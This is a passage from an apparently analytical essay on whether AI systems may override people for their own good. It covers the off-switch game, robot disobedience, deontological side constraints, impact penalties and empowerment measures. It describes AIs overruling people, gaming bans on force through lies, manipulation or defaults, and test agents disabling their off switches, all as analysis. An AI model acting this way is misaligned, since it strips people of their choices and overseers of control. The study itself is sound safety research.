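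A sufficiently advanced AI would make Stephen's objection much stronger. It could know someone's medical history and remember years of her conversations, so it would not have to rely on general assumptions about her. If its designers succeeded, it would also care about her welfare and have no interests of its own. If it also made better decisions about her life than she does, anyone who objects to paternalism only because outsiders judge badly would have no reason to object to the AI overruling her.

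Dworkin finds another argument in Mill, that being able to choose is good however wise or foolish the choice is. Mill thought a man's way of living was best "because it is his own mode". Feinberg similarly held that a person must be the one to decide whether to risk his life, because it is his. A homeowner may paint her house an ugly colour even if her neighbour has much better taste, and studying design would not give the neighbour the right to choose the colour. On this view, an AI's superior knowledge gives it a reason to advise people but no authority to overrule them.

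Feinberg held that this right to choose is absolute, at least against criminal law. *Feinberg's Anti-Paternalism and the Balancing Strategy* (2005) explains that, on his view, the right holds even when the harm is big and the coercion needed to prevent it is small. Arneson calls such absolutism fanaticism, because a tiny interference might prevent an enormous loss.

Arneson seems right about a single case. If an AI could save the mountaineer's life by keeping a gate shut for ten minutes, it is hard to insist that the AI must never do so. But an AI that controls gates, cars and pharmacies could find thousands of such cases a day. Arneson contrasts a seat-belt law with a theocracy that dictates nearly every important choice, and enough ten-minute interferences could move people from the first towards the second, and eventually all the way there. An AI that weighs interferences would have to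 count their total, which someone judging a single case would not see.

Another reply is that making one's own choices is part of living well. If so, an AI that makes someone healthier by running her life may still leave her worse off. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this to Nozick's experience machine, which gives people wonderful experiences while they float in a tank but, many people think, would not make their lives better. People may also learn to choose well by making choices. Pope, who defends hard paternalism, lists this developmental value of choice among the strongest standard objections to it. These are good reasons for an AI to interfere less, but it could include them in its calculations and still overrule someone when the benefit looked large enough, as it did with a finite penalty for coercion.

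Checking whether the AI knows better is another problem. People could test its short-term forecasts of storms or heart attacks against what happens, but it is much harder to test a claim that someone would have regretted an unusual career, especially if the AI has stopped her from trying it. Dworkin's burden of proof was supposed to make authorities produce evidence that others could assess. An AI whose reasons are beyond human understanding cannot meet that burden by explaining them, even if they are correct.

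Her later approval would not show that the AI was right to overrule her either. Dworkin describes parental paternalism as a wager that the child will one day see that the parents were right. An AI could win that wager by changing what she thinks, as the humanoids did when they operated on Sledge and left him content.

### A machine that defers because it is unsure

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when an AI has a reason to leave the final decision to people. In the game, a robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait for a human to either allow it or switch the robot off. The robot aims to do what is best for the human by her own standards, but it is unsure what that is.

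Suppose an AI is deciding whether to close the mountaineer's trail. Closing it is worth either +10 or −10 to her, and leaving it open is worth 0. If the AI is 60% sure that closing helps, closing without asking her is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average. If it asks her and she always answers correctly, the trail closes only when that helps, so asking is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. If she instead gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, asking is worth 0.6 × 0.9 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.1 × 10 = 5, which is still better than closing without asking.

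The comparison changes as the AI becomes more confident:

| AI's confidence that closing helps | Close at once | Ask, if she never errs | Ask, if she errs 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 8 |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 8.9 |

If the human never errs, the AI always does at least as well by asking her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove this in general for a rational human. If she errs 10% of the time, the AI stops asking once it is more than 90% confident, because it is then more likely to be right than she is.

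Higher stakes can make the AI overrule her at a much lower level of confidence. If closing the trail is worth +100 when it helps and still only −10 when it doesn't, and she still errs 10% of the time, the AI closes the trail once it is more than about 47% confident that closing will help. It will then overrule her even when it thinks closing is slightly more likely to be a mistake than not. But people may well judge more carefully when their lives are at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model a human who errs mostly in unimportant situations, which would make the AI defer more than this fixed error rate suggests.

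They also give an example in which deference would be absurd. A self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not let the toddler switch it off. The worry is that a sufficiently capable AI might judge every adult to be as unfit as a toddler to switch it off.

Designers can't solve this just by making the AI less certain. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) notes that a very uncertain robot keeps waiting for permission, which makes it too inefficient to be useful. Yet some uncertainty is essential when people make mistakes, as *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves for a version of the game in which the human first signals her preferences.

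The original game also assumes that the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about what she wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources might disable its off switch, learn from those sources and then decide. An AI that can read the mountaineer's messages has another source.

The mathematics captures only Mill's argument about who judges best, since the payoffs don't include a person's right to decide. The AI defers to a person because her answer contains useful information, and it stops deferring when the value of that information no longer outweighs the risk that she is wrong.

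### When disobedience helps

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) looks at the same conflict over a longer series of decisions. In its model, a human repeatedly gives a robot orders. She knows what she wants but sometimes gives the wrong order, with bad mistakes less likely than small ones. The paper compares a robot that always obeys with one that uses her past orders to estimate what she wants and does whatever scores best on that estimate, even if she has ordered something else.

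If the second robot has the right model of her and makes the best use of the evidence, it never does worse on average than the obedient one, and it does better unless she is perfectly rational. Milli and colleagues also ran simulations with ten possible actions, in which the robot had to learn how much the human cared about ten features of each action. As it learned, it obeyed less and served her better, until it obeyed only when her order was the best one. When she made more mistakes, disobedience eventually brought larger benefits, but they took longer to appear because the robot learned less from each order about what she wanted.

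The result can reverse when the robot's model leaves out something the mountaineer cares about. Suppose an AI assumes that she values only survival, comfort and money. Climbing is worse than staying home on all three, so under any weighting the AI will treat her order to open the trail as a mistake, however often she repeats it. In the simulations, robots with missing features obeyed too little and could do worse than a robot that always followed orders. Robots with irrelevant extra features obeyed more than they needed to, but still did better than the obedient robot.

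Milli and colleagues suggest a way to detect when a robot's model of what a person wants is missing something. The robot obeys for a trial period, ten orders in their simulation, and checks whether each order would have made sense to it if that order were all it knew about the person. If too many orders fail this check, the model is probably missing something, so the robot keeps obeying. They conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey but should lean towards obedience for now.

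This model differs greatly from an AI with police powers. It counts it as disobedience both when a household robot refuses to make its owner a fourth coffee and when an AI refuses to unlock her front door. Only the second coerces her, because she can still make the coffee herself but can't leave the house. The test for missing features also relies on whether her orders fit the AI's model of what she wants, and some orders can fit a bad model by accident. The case for leaning towards obedience is therefore stronger when the AI controls the locks, at least where her order puts nobody else in danger.

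### Humility

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Humble Superintelligence*, thinks developers could reduce the risk of extinction by making a superintelligent AI humble, cautious and multilateral. He compares such an AI to a professor who knows far more about Kant than her students and could out-argue any of them, but accepts that a student may be right about a passage. To stay humble among less capable people, the AI could imagine another superintelligence that disagrees with it.

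In the off-switch game, this sort of humility would keep the AI asking only while it remained unsure. Schwitzgebel's caution goes further, in that a cautious AI often refrains from doing what it thinks best because that would be disruptive. It tries a small step, sees how people react and waits before taking another. He objects to ethical theories that make everyone "a decider for the world", because a single dissenter can then impose an outcome that 99% of people consider worse. That is a serious danger with an AI that can act alone. But caution has risks too, since the feverish patient may leave before the AI has finished consulting anyone.

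Schwitzgebel also imagines a Daoist superintelligence that views people as a nature lover views wild animals, and lets their lives run their course even when that is painful. A commenter on his post replied that this attitude would give the AI almost unlimited licence to "manage" people. Rangers who love wild animals still fence them in and cull them. An AI that left people alone because it enjoyed watching them might start to interfere if they became less interesting.

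Multilaterality, which means seeking others' support before acting, looks more promising, but its value depends on whose support the AI seeks. Schwitzgebel mentions humans and other AI systems with different goals. Their agreement would be a useful check on a decision that affects a whole city. But if the AI wanted to stop the mountaineer's climb, it could have the support of her family, her neighbours and every other AI system and still be overruling the one person who, on Feinberg's view, has the right to decide.

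## Can rules let an AI protect people without licensing coercion?

A designer who does not want an AI to trade people's freedom for their safety could forbid it to coerce anyone, however much good the coercion would do. In 1974 Robert Nozick, who also wrote the six-part analysis of coercion, described two ways to build such a ban into a moral view. An AI designed in one of these ways would behave very differently from an AI designed in the other.

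Suppose a gang is about to abduct five people, and an AI could stop it by seizing the gang leader's innocent daughter and threatening to keep her. If the AI's goal is to minimise violations of people's rights, it weighs five abductions against one and seizes her. Nozick called someone who reasons like this a "utilitarian of rights". If the AI has a side constraint instead, it first rules out every option in which it violates someone's rights itself, then chooses the best of the rest. It can warn the five people or call the police, but if that fails, the gang abducts them. An AI instructed to minimise coercion could therefore still coerce someone to prevent more coercion by others, which a ban on coercion would forbid.

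Nozick also described a way to turn the side constraint back into a goal. The agent gives its own violations infinite negative weight, so that no number of other people's violations can outweigh one of its own. He dismissed this as a gimmick. It fails when the AI is unsure whether an act is a violation, though it might well appeal to an engineer because it needs only one change to a scoring function.

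### The paradox of deontology

If abductions are so bad, it seems strange to forbid one that would prevent five others. Philosophers call this the paradox of deontology. Deontology is the view that some acts are wrong even when they would have the best results.

Nozick replied that people are separate. Someone may put up with the dentist to avoid worse pain later, because the same person benefits. But when the AI seizes the daughter to free the five, she loses and other people gain, and no larger social being experiences both. This explains why she has a complaint, but the five are also separate people, each with only one life.

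The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* considers a bolder version, in which wrongs to different people do not add up, so five abductions are no worse than one. But then harms to different people presumably do not add up either, and an AI that accepted this would have no reason to send its only ambulance to five injured people rather than to one.

Many deontologists say instead that each agent is responsible for its own conduct. On this view, the gang is responsible for its abductions, and the AI's duty is to commit no wrongs itself. Critics find this self-absorbed, since it lets an agent avoid doing wrong while the world gets much worse. That objection seems weaker when the agent is an AI, because people have good reason to want its conduct to be predictable, whether or not they admire its character.

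But this reply does not settle a case in *The Intrapersonal Paradox of Deontology* (2019), in which an agent can prevent herself from killing five people only by killing one. If she should minimise her own killings, she should kill the one, but the paper rejects that view. Similarly, an AI that runs as thousands of copies for years might predict that a faulty update will make it wrongly confine five people next month unless it locks an innocent engineer out of the building today. To prevent the lockout, the designer has to apply the rule to each act separately, so that the AI cannot justify a violation now by the violations it would avoid later.

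Another reply does not focus on the agent. The philosopher Kieran Setiya thinks common-sense morality tells everyone, including bystanders, to prefer that nobody kills one person in order to prevent five other killings. *A New Paradox of Deontology* (2020) objects that this means preferring five killings to one. A defender can answer that killing someone as a means is a special kind of killing, but such a killing would have to be worse than five ordinary murders combined, which is disputable.

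Whatever the right reply is, a designer has practical reasons to prefer the side constraint. If an AI minimises violations, anyone could get it to attack an innocent person by credibly threatening to attack two. The gang gains nothing by threatening an AI that never responds this way. The side constraint also helps when the AI's forecasts are bad, because it stops the AI from seizing the daughter on a mistaken belief that this would save anyone.

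An absolute rule is hardest to defend when many lives are at stake. In the encyclopedia's example, a hidden nuclear device will kill a million people unless someone tortures an innocent person. Kant endorsed the saying "do justice though the world perish", whereas Nozick left open whether side constraints hold in such catastrophes. Some deontologists allow these constraints to be broken once enough lives are at stake. An AI that multiplies deaths by their probabilities could easily meet that condition, because a 0.1% chance of human extinction counts as 8 million expected deaths. The exception would therefore have to require near certainty as well as enormous stakes.

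### When nobody is certain

A ban on wronging people also has to cover acts that might wrong someone. *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (Jackson and Smith, 2006) describes a skier who is about to kill ten people by setting off an avalanche. Shooting him would save them, but nobody knows whether he is doing it on purpose. If it is absolutely wrong to kill someone who endangers others by accident, how sure does the shooter have to be that the skier is acting on purpose?

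Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, sets out three possible answers for absolute bans in general:

1. Any chance of a violation rules the act out. Almost every act carries some chance, so an AI following this rule could hardly close a door.
2. Only certainty rules the act out. Almost nothing is certain, so the ban almost never applies.
3. The act is out if the chance of a violation is above some limit, such as 5%.

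Nozick's gimmick leads straight to the first answer, because a tiny fraction of an infinite penalty is still infinite.

A limit on risk can allow each of two acts but forbid doing both. Suppose an AI may arrest someone if the chance that he is innocent is below 5%. It considers two arrests, each with an independent 4% chance of being a mistake. The limit allows each one. But the chance that both people are guilty is 0.96 × 0.96 = 0.9216, so the chance of wronging at least one of them is 7.84%. If the limit applies to the two arrests together, the AI may make either but not both, even though neither makes the other riskier.

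Applying the limit to the whole series does not help much. An AI that makes 1,000 arrests could accept only about a 1 in 19,500 chance of a mistake in each, a standard few real arrests would meet. Huemer points out that such a cap would rule out almost any criminal justice system in a large society, because courts that try millions of people are practically sure to punish somebody innocent. It is also unclear whose acts belong to the series. If each agent has its own risk allowance, a jury that convicted someone yesterday despite a 4% chance of innocence has to be stricter today, and an AI might get a fresh allowance by starting another copy of itself.

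The limit could instead apply to each potential victim, so that no individual runs more than a certain risk of suffering a wrong. Huemer's counterexample is a soldier who has several ways of ending a just war, each of which would save many more people than it killed. Under a 10% limit, he may not shoot the enemy leader's brother, because there is a 10.1% chance that the brother is an innocent non-combatant. But he may have a computer pick one of ten cities at random and destroy it with a nuclear missile, killing a million innocent people, because each inhabitant of the ten cities runs only a 10% risk. An AI under this kind of rule could lock up people chosen by lottery and stay within its limit.

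Huemer would give up absolute bans. A 4% chance of wronging someone would then count 4% as much as certainly wronging them, and these amounts could be added together without trouble. But this amounts to the finite penalty *p*, so a large enough disaster would outweigh it.

A rule avoids part of the difficulty if it depends on facts the AI can be nearly certain of. The AI may not know whether a man is innocent, but it usually knows whether a judge has signed a warrant, and it almost always knows whether it has sent a command to lock a door. A rule like "never send a lock command without a warrant" can therefore be close to absolute. An AI that follows this rule will still help to confine some innocent people, but it won't have to guess who is innocent.

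Huemer considers a similar approach for humans, who seem to know their own intentions better than the results of their acts. He rejects it because someone who intends to harm a particular person still has to consider how likely that person is to be innocent. A warrant rule leaves that question to a judge, who must accept some risk of error but doesn't operate at the scale of a machine making thousands of arrests a day.

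### What a ban on force leaves open

An AI that has the goal of keeping people alive and a ban on using force will look for other ways to protect them. To stop the mountaineer from climbing, it could falsely tell her that the road is closed or fill her phone with pictures of dead climbers. It could also change the rules so that her permit lapses unless she renews it every morning, which involves neither force nor a lie.

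The legal scholar Leo Katz calls this kind of manoeuvring around rules "avoision". Deontologists use fine distinctions to narrow their duties, and an AI could use some of those listed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy to get around its rules. One is between causing a harm and enabling someone else to cause it, so an AI that may not confine a man could give his address to people who will. Withdrawing a protection that one has provided can also count as merely allowing a harm, so the AI might stop guarding a family that ignores its advice. People exploit such distinctions too, but they rarely search through thousands of options for one that just stays within the rules.

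The designer can add a ban on manipulation, but manipulation is harder to define than force because an honest warning also changes what people do, sometimes by frightening them. One test is whether the influence would still work if the person knew exactly what the AI was doing and why. A true warning about the route passes this test, but the claim about the road fails it, and the pictures probably do too.

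Defaults are harder still, because no setting is neutral. An AI that issues climbing permits has to choose an expiry date, and any date will stop a few people from climbing. A rule could require that opting out of a default take no more effort than keeping it. The default would still not be neutral, but an inspector could check compliance by timing how long each takes.

### Defining harm

Instead of listing forbidden methods, the designer could forbid the AI to harm anyone, provided it has an exact definition of harm. Richens, Beard and Thompson gave one in *Counterfactual harm* (2022). They compare what happened to a person with what would have happened if the AI had taken some default action, such as doing nothing. With *U* for how well things go for her, the harm is:

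harm = E[max(0, *U*(default) − *U*(actual))]

E averages over what might have happened under the default, given what did happen. If the AI left her no worse off, the harm is zero. No one can observe the default outcome, so the AI has to estimate it from a causal model.

Suppose 50 out of 100 patients would survive without treatment. Drug A saves 30 of the other 50. Drug B saves all 50 but kills 20 patients who would have lived. Both drugs leave 80 survivors, so an AI that counts deaths rates them equally. By the counterfactual definition, drug A harms nobody and drug B harms 20 people. Richens and colleagues subtract a multiple of the expected harm from the AI's score. In a statistical model of drug dosing, their method chose much less harmful doses that worked just as well.

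The basic definition misses harm that something else would have caused anyway. Suppose two security AIs work in the same building, and one locks an innocent man in a storeroom just before the other would have. By this definition, the first AI did not harm him, because he would have been locked up even if it had done nothing, and the second did not harm him, because it did nothing.

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern deal with such cases in *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) by asking what actually caused the outcome. Their account of causation allows us to hold fixed the fact that the second AI never touched the door. The man would then have been free if the first AI had not acted, so the first AI caused his confinement. Roughly, they define an act as harming someone if it causes an outcome that is worse for that person than an alternative and below some default level of well-being.

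A lot depends on the default level. Suppose the patient whose fever has dropped insists on leaving the hospital, and dies. If the default is staying alive, the AI harmed him by opening the door, because he would have lived if it had kept the door locked. An AI that foresaw his death and was absolutely forbidden to cause harm would have to hold him there. The designer can avoid this by choosing a default that reflects the patient's right to leave. But then the designer has already decided that the patient's choice matters more than his life, and the definition of harm only repeats that decision.

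### Defending one person against another

Even a well-written ban on coercion needs an exception if the AI is to stop a man from killing his former partner. Law and ethics commonly allow force to defend others under conditions of necessity, proportionality, imminence and liability, though the details vary.

Force is necessary if nothing milder would stop the attack. The AI at the partner's door has to predict how the man would respond to a locked door, an alarm, a conversation or a robot that pins him down. A police officer may shoot early because waiting could get her killed, but a robot can wait and risk some damage to itself. Force that would be necessary for the officer may therefore be unnecessary for the robot, so an AI's exception should probably be narrower than hers.

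Proportionality compares the harm force does with the harm it prevents. It could justify breaking a man's arm to stop a murder, but not to save a window. The AI therefore has to rank injuries and decide how much the number of people affected matters. If confining 1,000 people for a day to prevent one murder could be proportionate, the exception would allow the same weighing of harms that the ban was supposed to end.

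The liability condition blocks most of that, because it allows force only against someone who has lost his usual protection from it, typically by wrongly threatening somebody. But innocent people can also be threats. Nozick imagined a third party throwing an innocent person down a well onto someone at the bottom, and asked whether the one at the bottom may use a ray gun on the falling person. He thought such cases needed their own principles. A man with a knife could be a murderer, an actor or a delirious patient, and may look similar on camera in each case. So the AI has to estimate how likely he is to be liable, which brings back the threshold problem. It could at least prefer force that does little lasting damage to someone it has misjudged.

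A capable AI would make imminence the hardest condition to defend. This condition requires that the attack has begun or is about to begin. It exists partly because people are bad at predicting attacks far ahead, and because there is usually time to try something milder until the last moment. An AI that forecast attacks well could argue that the last moment is too late. Suppose it identifies 1,000 men who each have a 5% chance of attacking someone this year. Confining them all would stop about 50 attackers, but it would also lock up about 950 men who would have attacked nobody.

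Better forecasts would shrink the 950, but waiting would still leave each man a chance to change his mind. It would also give other people evidence they can check, since a judge can review footage of a man breaking down a door far more easily than a probability. These seem like good reasons to keep the condition even for an AI with excellent forecasts.

If the AI has to meet all four conditions, it can stop the man at the door. It can't remove residents from a flood plain for their own safety, because they are not attacking anyone. It also can't lock up a million people who know how to engineer a virus, when almost none of them would ever do it.

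### Habits instead of goals

A side constraint leaves the AI's protective goal in place, so the AI still has a reason to look for gaps in the constraint. Another approach is to leave out the goal. Forethought's *AI should be a good citizen, not just a good assistant*, a 2026 essay from a group that researches the transition to advanced AI, argues that AI systems should sometimes benefit society without being asked. Forethought calls the tendencies to do so "proactive prosocial drives" and suggests five ways to keep them from becoming a reason to seize power.

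Forethought's examples include a delivery driver who notices that an elderly resident has not collected his post for days and knocks to see if he is all right. An AI that manages a block of flats could do much the same. Forethought's first suggestion is to give the AI virtues, rules and simple heuristics, such as "check on residents who seem to be in trouble", rather than a goal of keeping residents alive. The AI needs very little control over the building to follow that rule, so it has little reason to seek more.

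An AI trained to follow habits might fail to help in situations nobody foresaw, even where an AI that cared about the outcome might find a way. Forethought thinks this may be worth accepting, since humans and separate AI systems can work out beforehand which habits would do the most good, and developers can retrain the AI when the world changes. Forethought admits that some risk remains because even a simple rule can refer to an outcome; for example, an AI trained to check on people in trouble might end up with the goal of eliminating trouble altogether.

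The drives can also depend on context. For example, the urge to check on someone might activate only when their post piles up. Different copies of the AI will then have different drives at any given time, which makes it harder for them to conspire. But a drive that depends on familiar signs may not activate in an unfamiliar emergency.

Forethought would also rank the drives below harmlessness, acceptance of human correction, and rules such as "don't deceive" and "don't break the law". The AI would then have to stand by whenever helping would break one of those rules, even a badly drafted one. This ranking keeps the AI from coercing people only if the higher rules forbid coercion, which is difficult to do.

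Another suggestion is for developers to do little long-horizon training on these drives, meaning training that rewards a model for results many steps away. This makes the AI less likely to take power to serve these drives, but it gives up some of their benefits. The AI in the block of flats might be good at noticing uncollected post but bad at preventing a danger that builds up over years, such as decaying wiring.

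The last option is to put the drives in the system prompt, the instructions a model reads before each conversation, rather than train them into the model. If the developer publishes the prompt, everyone can see what the drives are. Forethought expects these drives to be less sophisticated, and believes that harmlessness, for example, works much less well when it exists only in the prompt. As a compromise, developers could train the behaviour on many examples but have it switch on only when the prompt includes an instruction for it, though whoever writes the prompt could still leave that instruction out.

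Forethought's essay recommends that all such drives be uncontroversial and public, so that companies cannot use them to promote their own politics. A commenter objected that no social drive is uncontroversial. Knocking on a pensioner's door is nearly so, but compulsory vaccination is plainly controversial. Forethought also concedes that the drives would make misbehaviour harder to diagnose. If developers caught an AI sabotaging safety research, they might not be able to tell whether it was seeking power or had decided that the research was dangerous to the public. Forethought therefore suggests leaving the drives out of at least some of the systems that AI companies use internally, where a hostile AI could sabotage its successors.

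Most of Forethought's examples involve noticing something and speaking up, which requires no coercive authority. For example, a city planner raises the risk of flooding, and a contractor reports a dangerous design. The proposal seems to suit an AI that advises, but a robot at the former partner's door would still need rules about force.

### A steward of human choice

*A testable framework for AI alignment* (Habdank, 2026) proposes a rule that puts people's choices above their survival. The rule is part of Simulation Theology, a worldview in which an outside being runs the universe as a simulation to gather data from human lives. If an AI coerces people, their lives no longer reflect their own choices, which spoils the data. The being might then end the simulation, and the AI with it. Habdank offers this worldview as a hypothesis for training an AI and does not claim that it is true.

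The rule makes the AI "a steward of human choice". The AI helps people carry out their choices, does not replace those choices with its own, and does not let one person use it against another. If a competent patient understands the danger and refuses treatment, the AI may offer help and information but must not impose them, even to save his life. If a patient is unconscious, the AI treats him, because keeping him alive leaves him able to refuse help later.

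Habdank also lets the AI protect one person from another. He argues that the rule allows this because it never covered choices to coerce or harm someone else. But he forbids the AI to coerce anyone on another person's behalf, and holding the man away from his former partner seems to require that. If protection is an exception, the rule needs conditions such as necessity and proportionality, and Habdank gives none.

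A more useful part of the proposal requires the AI to act on what it can see. It may not intervene for the sake of a speculative, distant benefit or refuse to help someone because of a speculative, distant harm. This would stop it from imprisoning a million people over a 0.1% chance of extinction, but might also stop it from acting on a distant danger that turned out to be real.

The AI still has to judge who is competent, which gives it the same room to override people's choices as Feinberg's sliding standard does. The rule also gives little guidance when people's choices conflict but nobody is threatening anyone, as when half the residents of a building want the front door locked at night and the other half do not. As Habdank acknowledges, alignment that rests on the worldview weakens if the AI stops believing in it.

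Nobody has tested the rule. Habdank reports no experimental results and has not trained Simulation Theology into any model. He proposes comparing nine versions of the same model, one of which would learn the worldview's commitments as plain rules, without the story about a simulation. If that version did as well as the one taught the full worldview, he would prefer the plain rules. He would mainly measure how often the models act covertly, whether they behave differently when they think nobody is watching, and whether they accept shutdown. None of these measurements would directly show whether an AI that controls a hospital door lets a competent patient leave.

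## Can an AI be built to protect people's ability to choose?

Habdank's steward of human choice depends on the AI reading a rule the way its author meant it. Some computer scientists have tried a more mechanical approach, in which they measure how many options are open and include that number in the AI's objective. The AI then scores lower on its objective when it closes options off.

*Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* (Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew, 2023) gives one reason to build an AI that protects people's ability to choose. An AI that does what people intend can also change what they intend, so people could get everything they ask for and still decide less and less for themselves. The researchers therefore want designers to make long-term human agency a separate requirement. They also think AI systems will increasingly have to judge whether agency is being preserved, so it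 matters how an AI would measure it.

### Penalties for closing off options

An impact penalty is a cost in an AI's objective for changing what can still be achieved in its surroundings. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, wanted an agent that avoids smashing vases on its way across a room without needing a list of everything it mustn't smash. At each step, their agent receives:

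task reward − β × *d*(*s*; *s*′)

Here *s* is the current state of the world, *s*′ is a baseline state to compare it with, *d* measures how far *s* falls short of *s*′, and β sets how heavily that shortfall is penalized. A robot will walk around a vase because breaking it would save only a second, which is worth less than the penalty. It will still break eggs to make an omelette, because it can't make one otherwise and the reward is larger than the penalty.

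Their measure, relative reachability, is:

*d*(*s*; *s*′) = (1/*N*) × Σ max(*R*(*s*′; *x*) − *R*(*s*; *x*), 0)

The sum runs over all *N* possible states *x*. *R*(*s*; *x*) is how easily the agent can get from *s* to *x*. It is 1 if the agent is already there, lower if the trip takes longer, and 0 if the agent can never get there. If an action permanently cuts off 10 of 100 states that the agent could otherwise have reached immediately, the penalty is about 0.1.

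Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaced the states with goals. Their method, attainable utility preservation, gives the agent some auxiliary goals besides its task and computes:

penalty = Σ |*Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) − *Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅)|

*Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) is the most reward the agent could still collect under auxiliary goal *i* after taking action *a* in state *s*, and ∅ means doing nothing. The agent divides the penalty by the sum of the *Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅), multiplies it by a weight λ, and subtracts the result from its task reward.

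The auxiliary goals can be random. Spilling paint on a factory floor interferes with many goals, so it probably interferes with whatever goal the designer should have specified. In tests on small grids, five random goals were enough to prevent side effects.

The vertical bars mean that the penalty counts gains as well as losses. When someone is about to switch the agent off, it can hide to keep options it would otherwise lose, and a penalty on losses alone would not discourage this. In one test, agents penalised only for losses disabled their off switch, while an agent penalised for any change did not, provided it could plan several steps ahead. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) gives a similar reason for counting every change. Penalising gains would also help discourage an AI with police powers from acquiring more.

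But both formulas measure the agent's options. If an AI locks the mountaineer in her house and can unlock the door at any time, it can still do nearly everything it could do before, so its penalty is tiny even though she has lost almost all of her options.

Both penalties are also finite, so a large enough disaster outweighs them, just as it outweighed the penalty *p* in the flood example. Raising the weight λ doesn't help much, because Turner and colleagues' agent never finished its task when λ was above 1.

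### Choosing the baseline

The obvious baseline is the state of the world when the agent started. Krakovna and colleagues tested this in a simulated restaurant where a conveyor belt carries sushi towards a hungry customer. Once the customer eats it, the agent can no longer reach any state in which the sushi exists. Agents with either kind of penalty took the sushi off the belt, although this got them no closer to their goal. An AI that ran a city on this principle would have a reason to stop people from doing anything they couldn't undo, such as felling a tree or having a child.

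Another baseline is the world as it would have been if the agent had never acted. The customer then gets the sushi, but the agent can end up undoing its own work. When the researchers rewarded an agent for saving a vase from falling off the belt, it saved the vase, collected the reward and then put the vase back to break, as it would have without the agent. A rescue robot built this way might likewise put a drowning man back in the river after pulling him out.

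Comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment avoids both results, and relative reachability and attainable utility preservation performed well with this baseline. The designer still has to define "nothing". In an example from Krakovna and colleagues, a car on a winding road would crash if it did nothing, so it gets no penalty for spilling the passenger's coffee.

Whether an AI that controls a hospital door is penalized for keeping a competent patient inside depends on how "doing nothing" is defined. If the door stays locked unless the AI opens it, keeping the patient inside counts as doing nothing and carries no penalty, but if the door is open by default, the AI is penalized for locking it. The designer has to decide which default the patient is entitled to, just as Wertheimer had to decide what people are owed before he could call a proposal a threat.

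### Empowerment

To protect a person's options, the AI needs a measure of hers. Empowerment measures how far a person's actions can determine what happens next. Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv defined it in 2005, using information theory:

*E* = max *I*(*A*; *S*′)

*A* is the action a person takes and *S*′ is the state that follows. The mutual information, *I*(*A*; *S*′), is how much we would learn about that state from knowing her action, measured in bits. The maximum is taken over all the probabilities she could assign to her actions. If eight actions lead reliably to eight different futures, she has 3 bits, because it takes three yes-or-no answers to pick out one of eight. If she is in a cell where every action leads to the same future, she has 0 bits. She also has 0 bits if the outcome is random and her action doesn't affect the odds.

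Klyubin and his colleagues meant empowerment as a measure of any agent's control over its surroundings, and later researchers tried building AI systems that increase it for one human user. Krakovna and colleagues point out that empowerment doesn't depend on which particular futures are available, so it can stay the same when an agent destroys one option and supplies another. For example, an AI could close a woman's church and open a casino without reducing her empowerment.

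It also assumes that people make perfect use of their options. A woman facing ten thousand unlabelled buttons, each with a different reliable effect, has over 13 bits of empowerment, even though she has little idea which button would get her what she wants.

### Counting the goals a person can reach

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, try to fix this by starting from goals. They define a goal as a set of states that a person might want the world to be in. For each of a wide range of possible goals, their robot estimates how likely the person would be to achieve it if she had it. The robot never tries to work out which goal she actually has.

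This differs substantially from the off-switch game, where the robot learns what a person wants and overrules her once it is confident enough. A robot that makes no estimate of what she wants can't overrule her on that basis.

The AI does estimate how competent the person is. Heitzig and Potham assume that people act partly from habit and social norms, and otherwise choose with some error, taking an action *a* with a probability proportional to e^(β*Q*(*a*)). *Q*(*a*) is how likely she thinks *a* is to achieve her goal, and β (unrelated to the weight in the impact penalty) is her rationality. At β = 0 she picks at random, and at a very high β she nearly always picks what looks best to her.

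The robot also models her as expecting it to do the worst its commitments allow. This deliberately unrealistic assumption gives the robot a reason to make commitments, for example by labelling its buttons, because she can plan better once she knows what it won't do.

A person's power is then:

*W* = log₂ Σ *V*(*g*)^ζ

The sum runs over her possible goals *g*. *V*(*g*) is the probability that she reaches *g* if she wants it, and ζ, which is set to 2, makes unreliable options count for less. If she can reach either of two goals for certain, she has log₂(1 + 1) = 1 bit. If she has four goals and would reach each half the time, she has log₂(4 × ¼) = 0 bits.

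Because the person choosing makes mistakes, adding options eventually reduces her power. Heitzig and Potham calculate that the robot would offer about (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1) options, or about six when β = 2 and ζ = 2.

To combine many people, the robot first converts each person's power into an effective number of goals, *X* = 2^*W*. It then scores a moment as:

*U* = −(Σ *X*^(−ξ))^η

This sum runs over people. ξ controls how much priority goes to those with the least power, and η, which is above 1, gives more weight to moments of very low power. With ξ = 1, each person contributes 1/*X*, so someone with two options adds far more to the total than someone with two hundred.

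Heitzig and Potham set the parameter ξ to 1 to protect a person's last choice. With this setting, each person adds 1 divided by their number of options to a total that the robot tries to keep low. If two people have two options each, the total is ½ + ½ = 1. If the robot leaves one of them with a single option, that person alone adds 1, so the total stays above 1 no matter how many options the robot gives the other.

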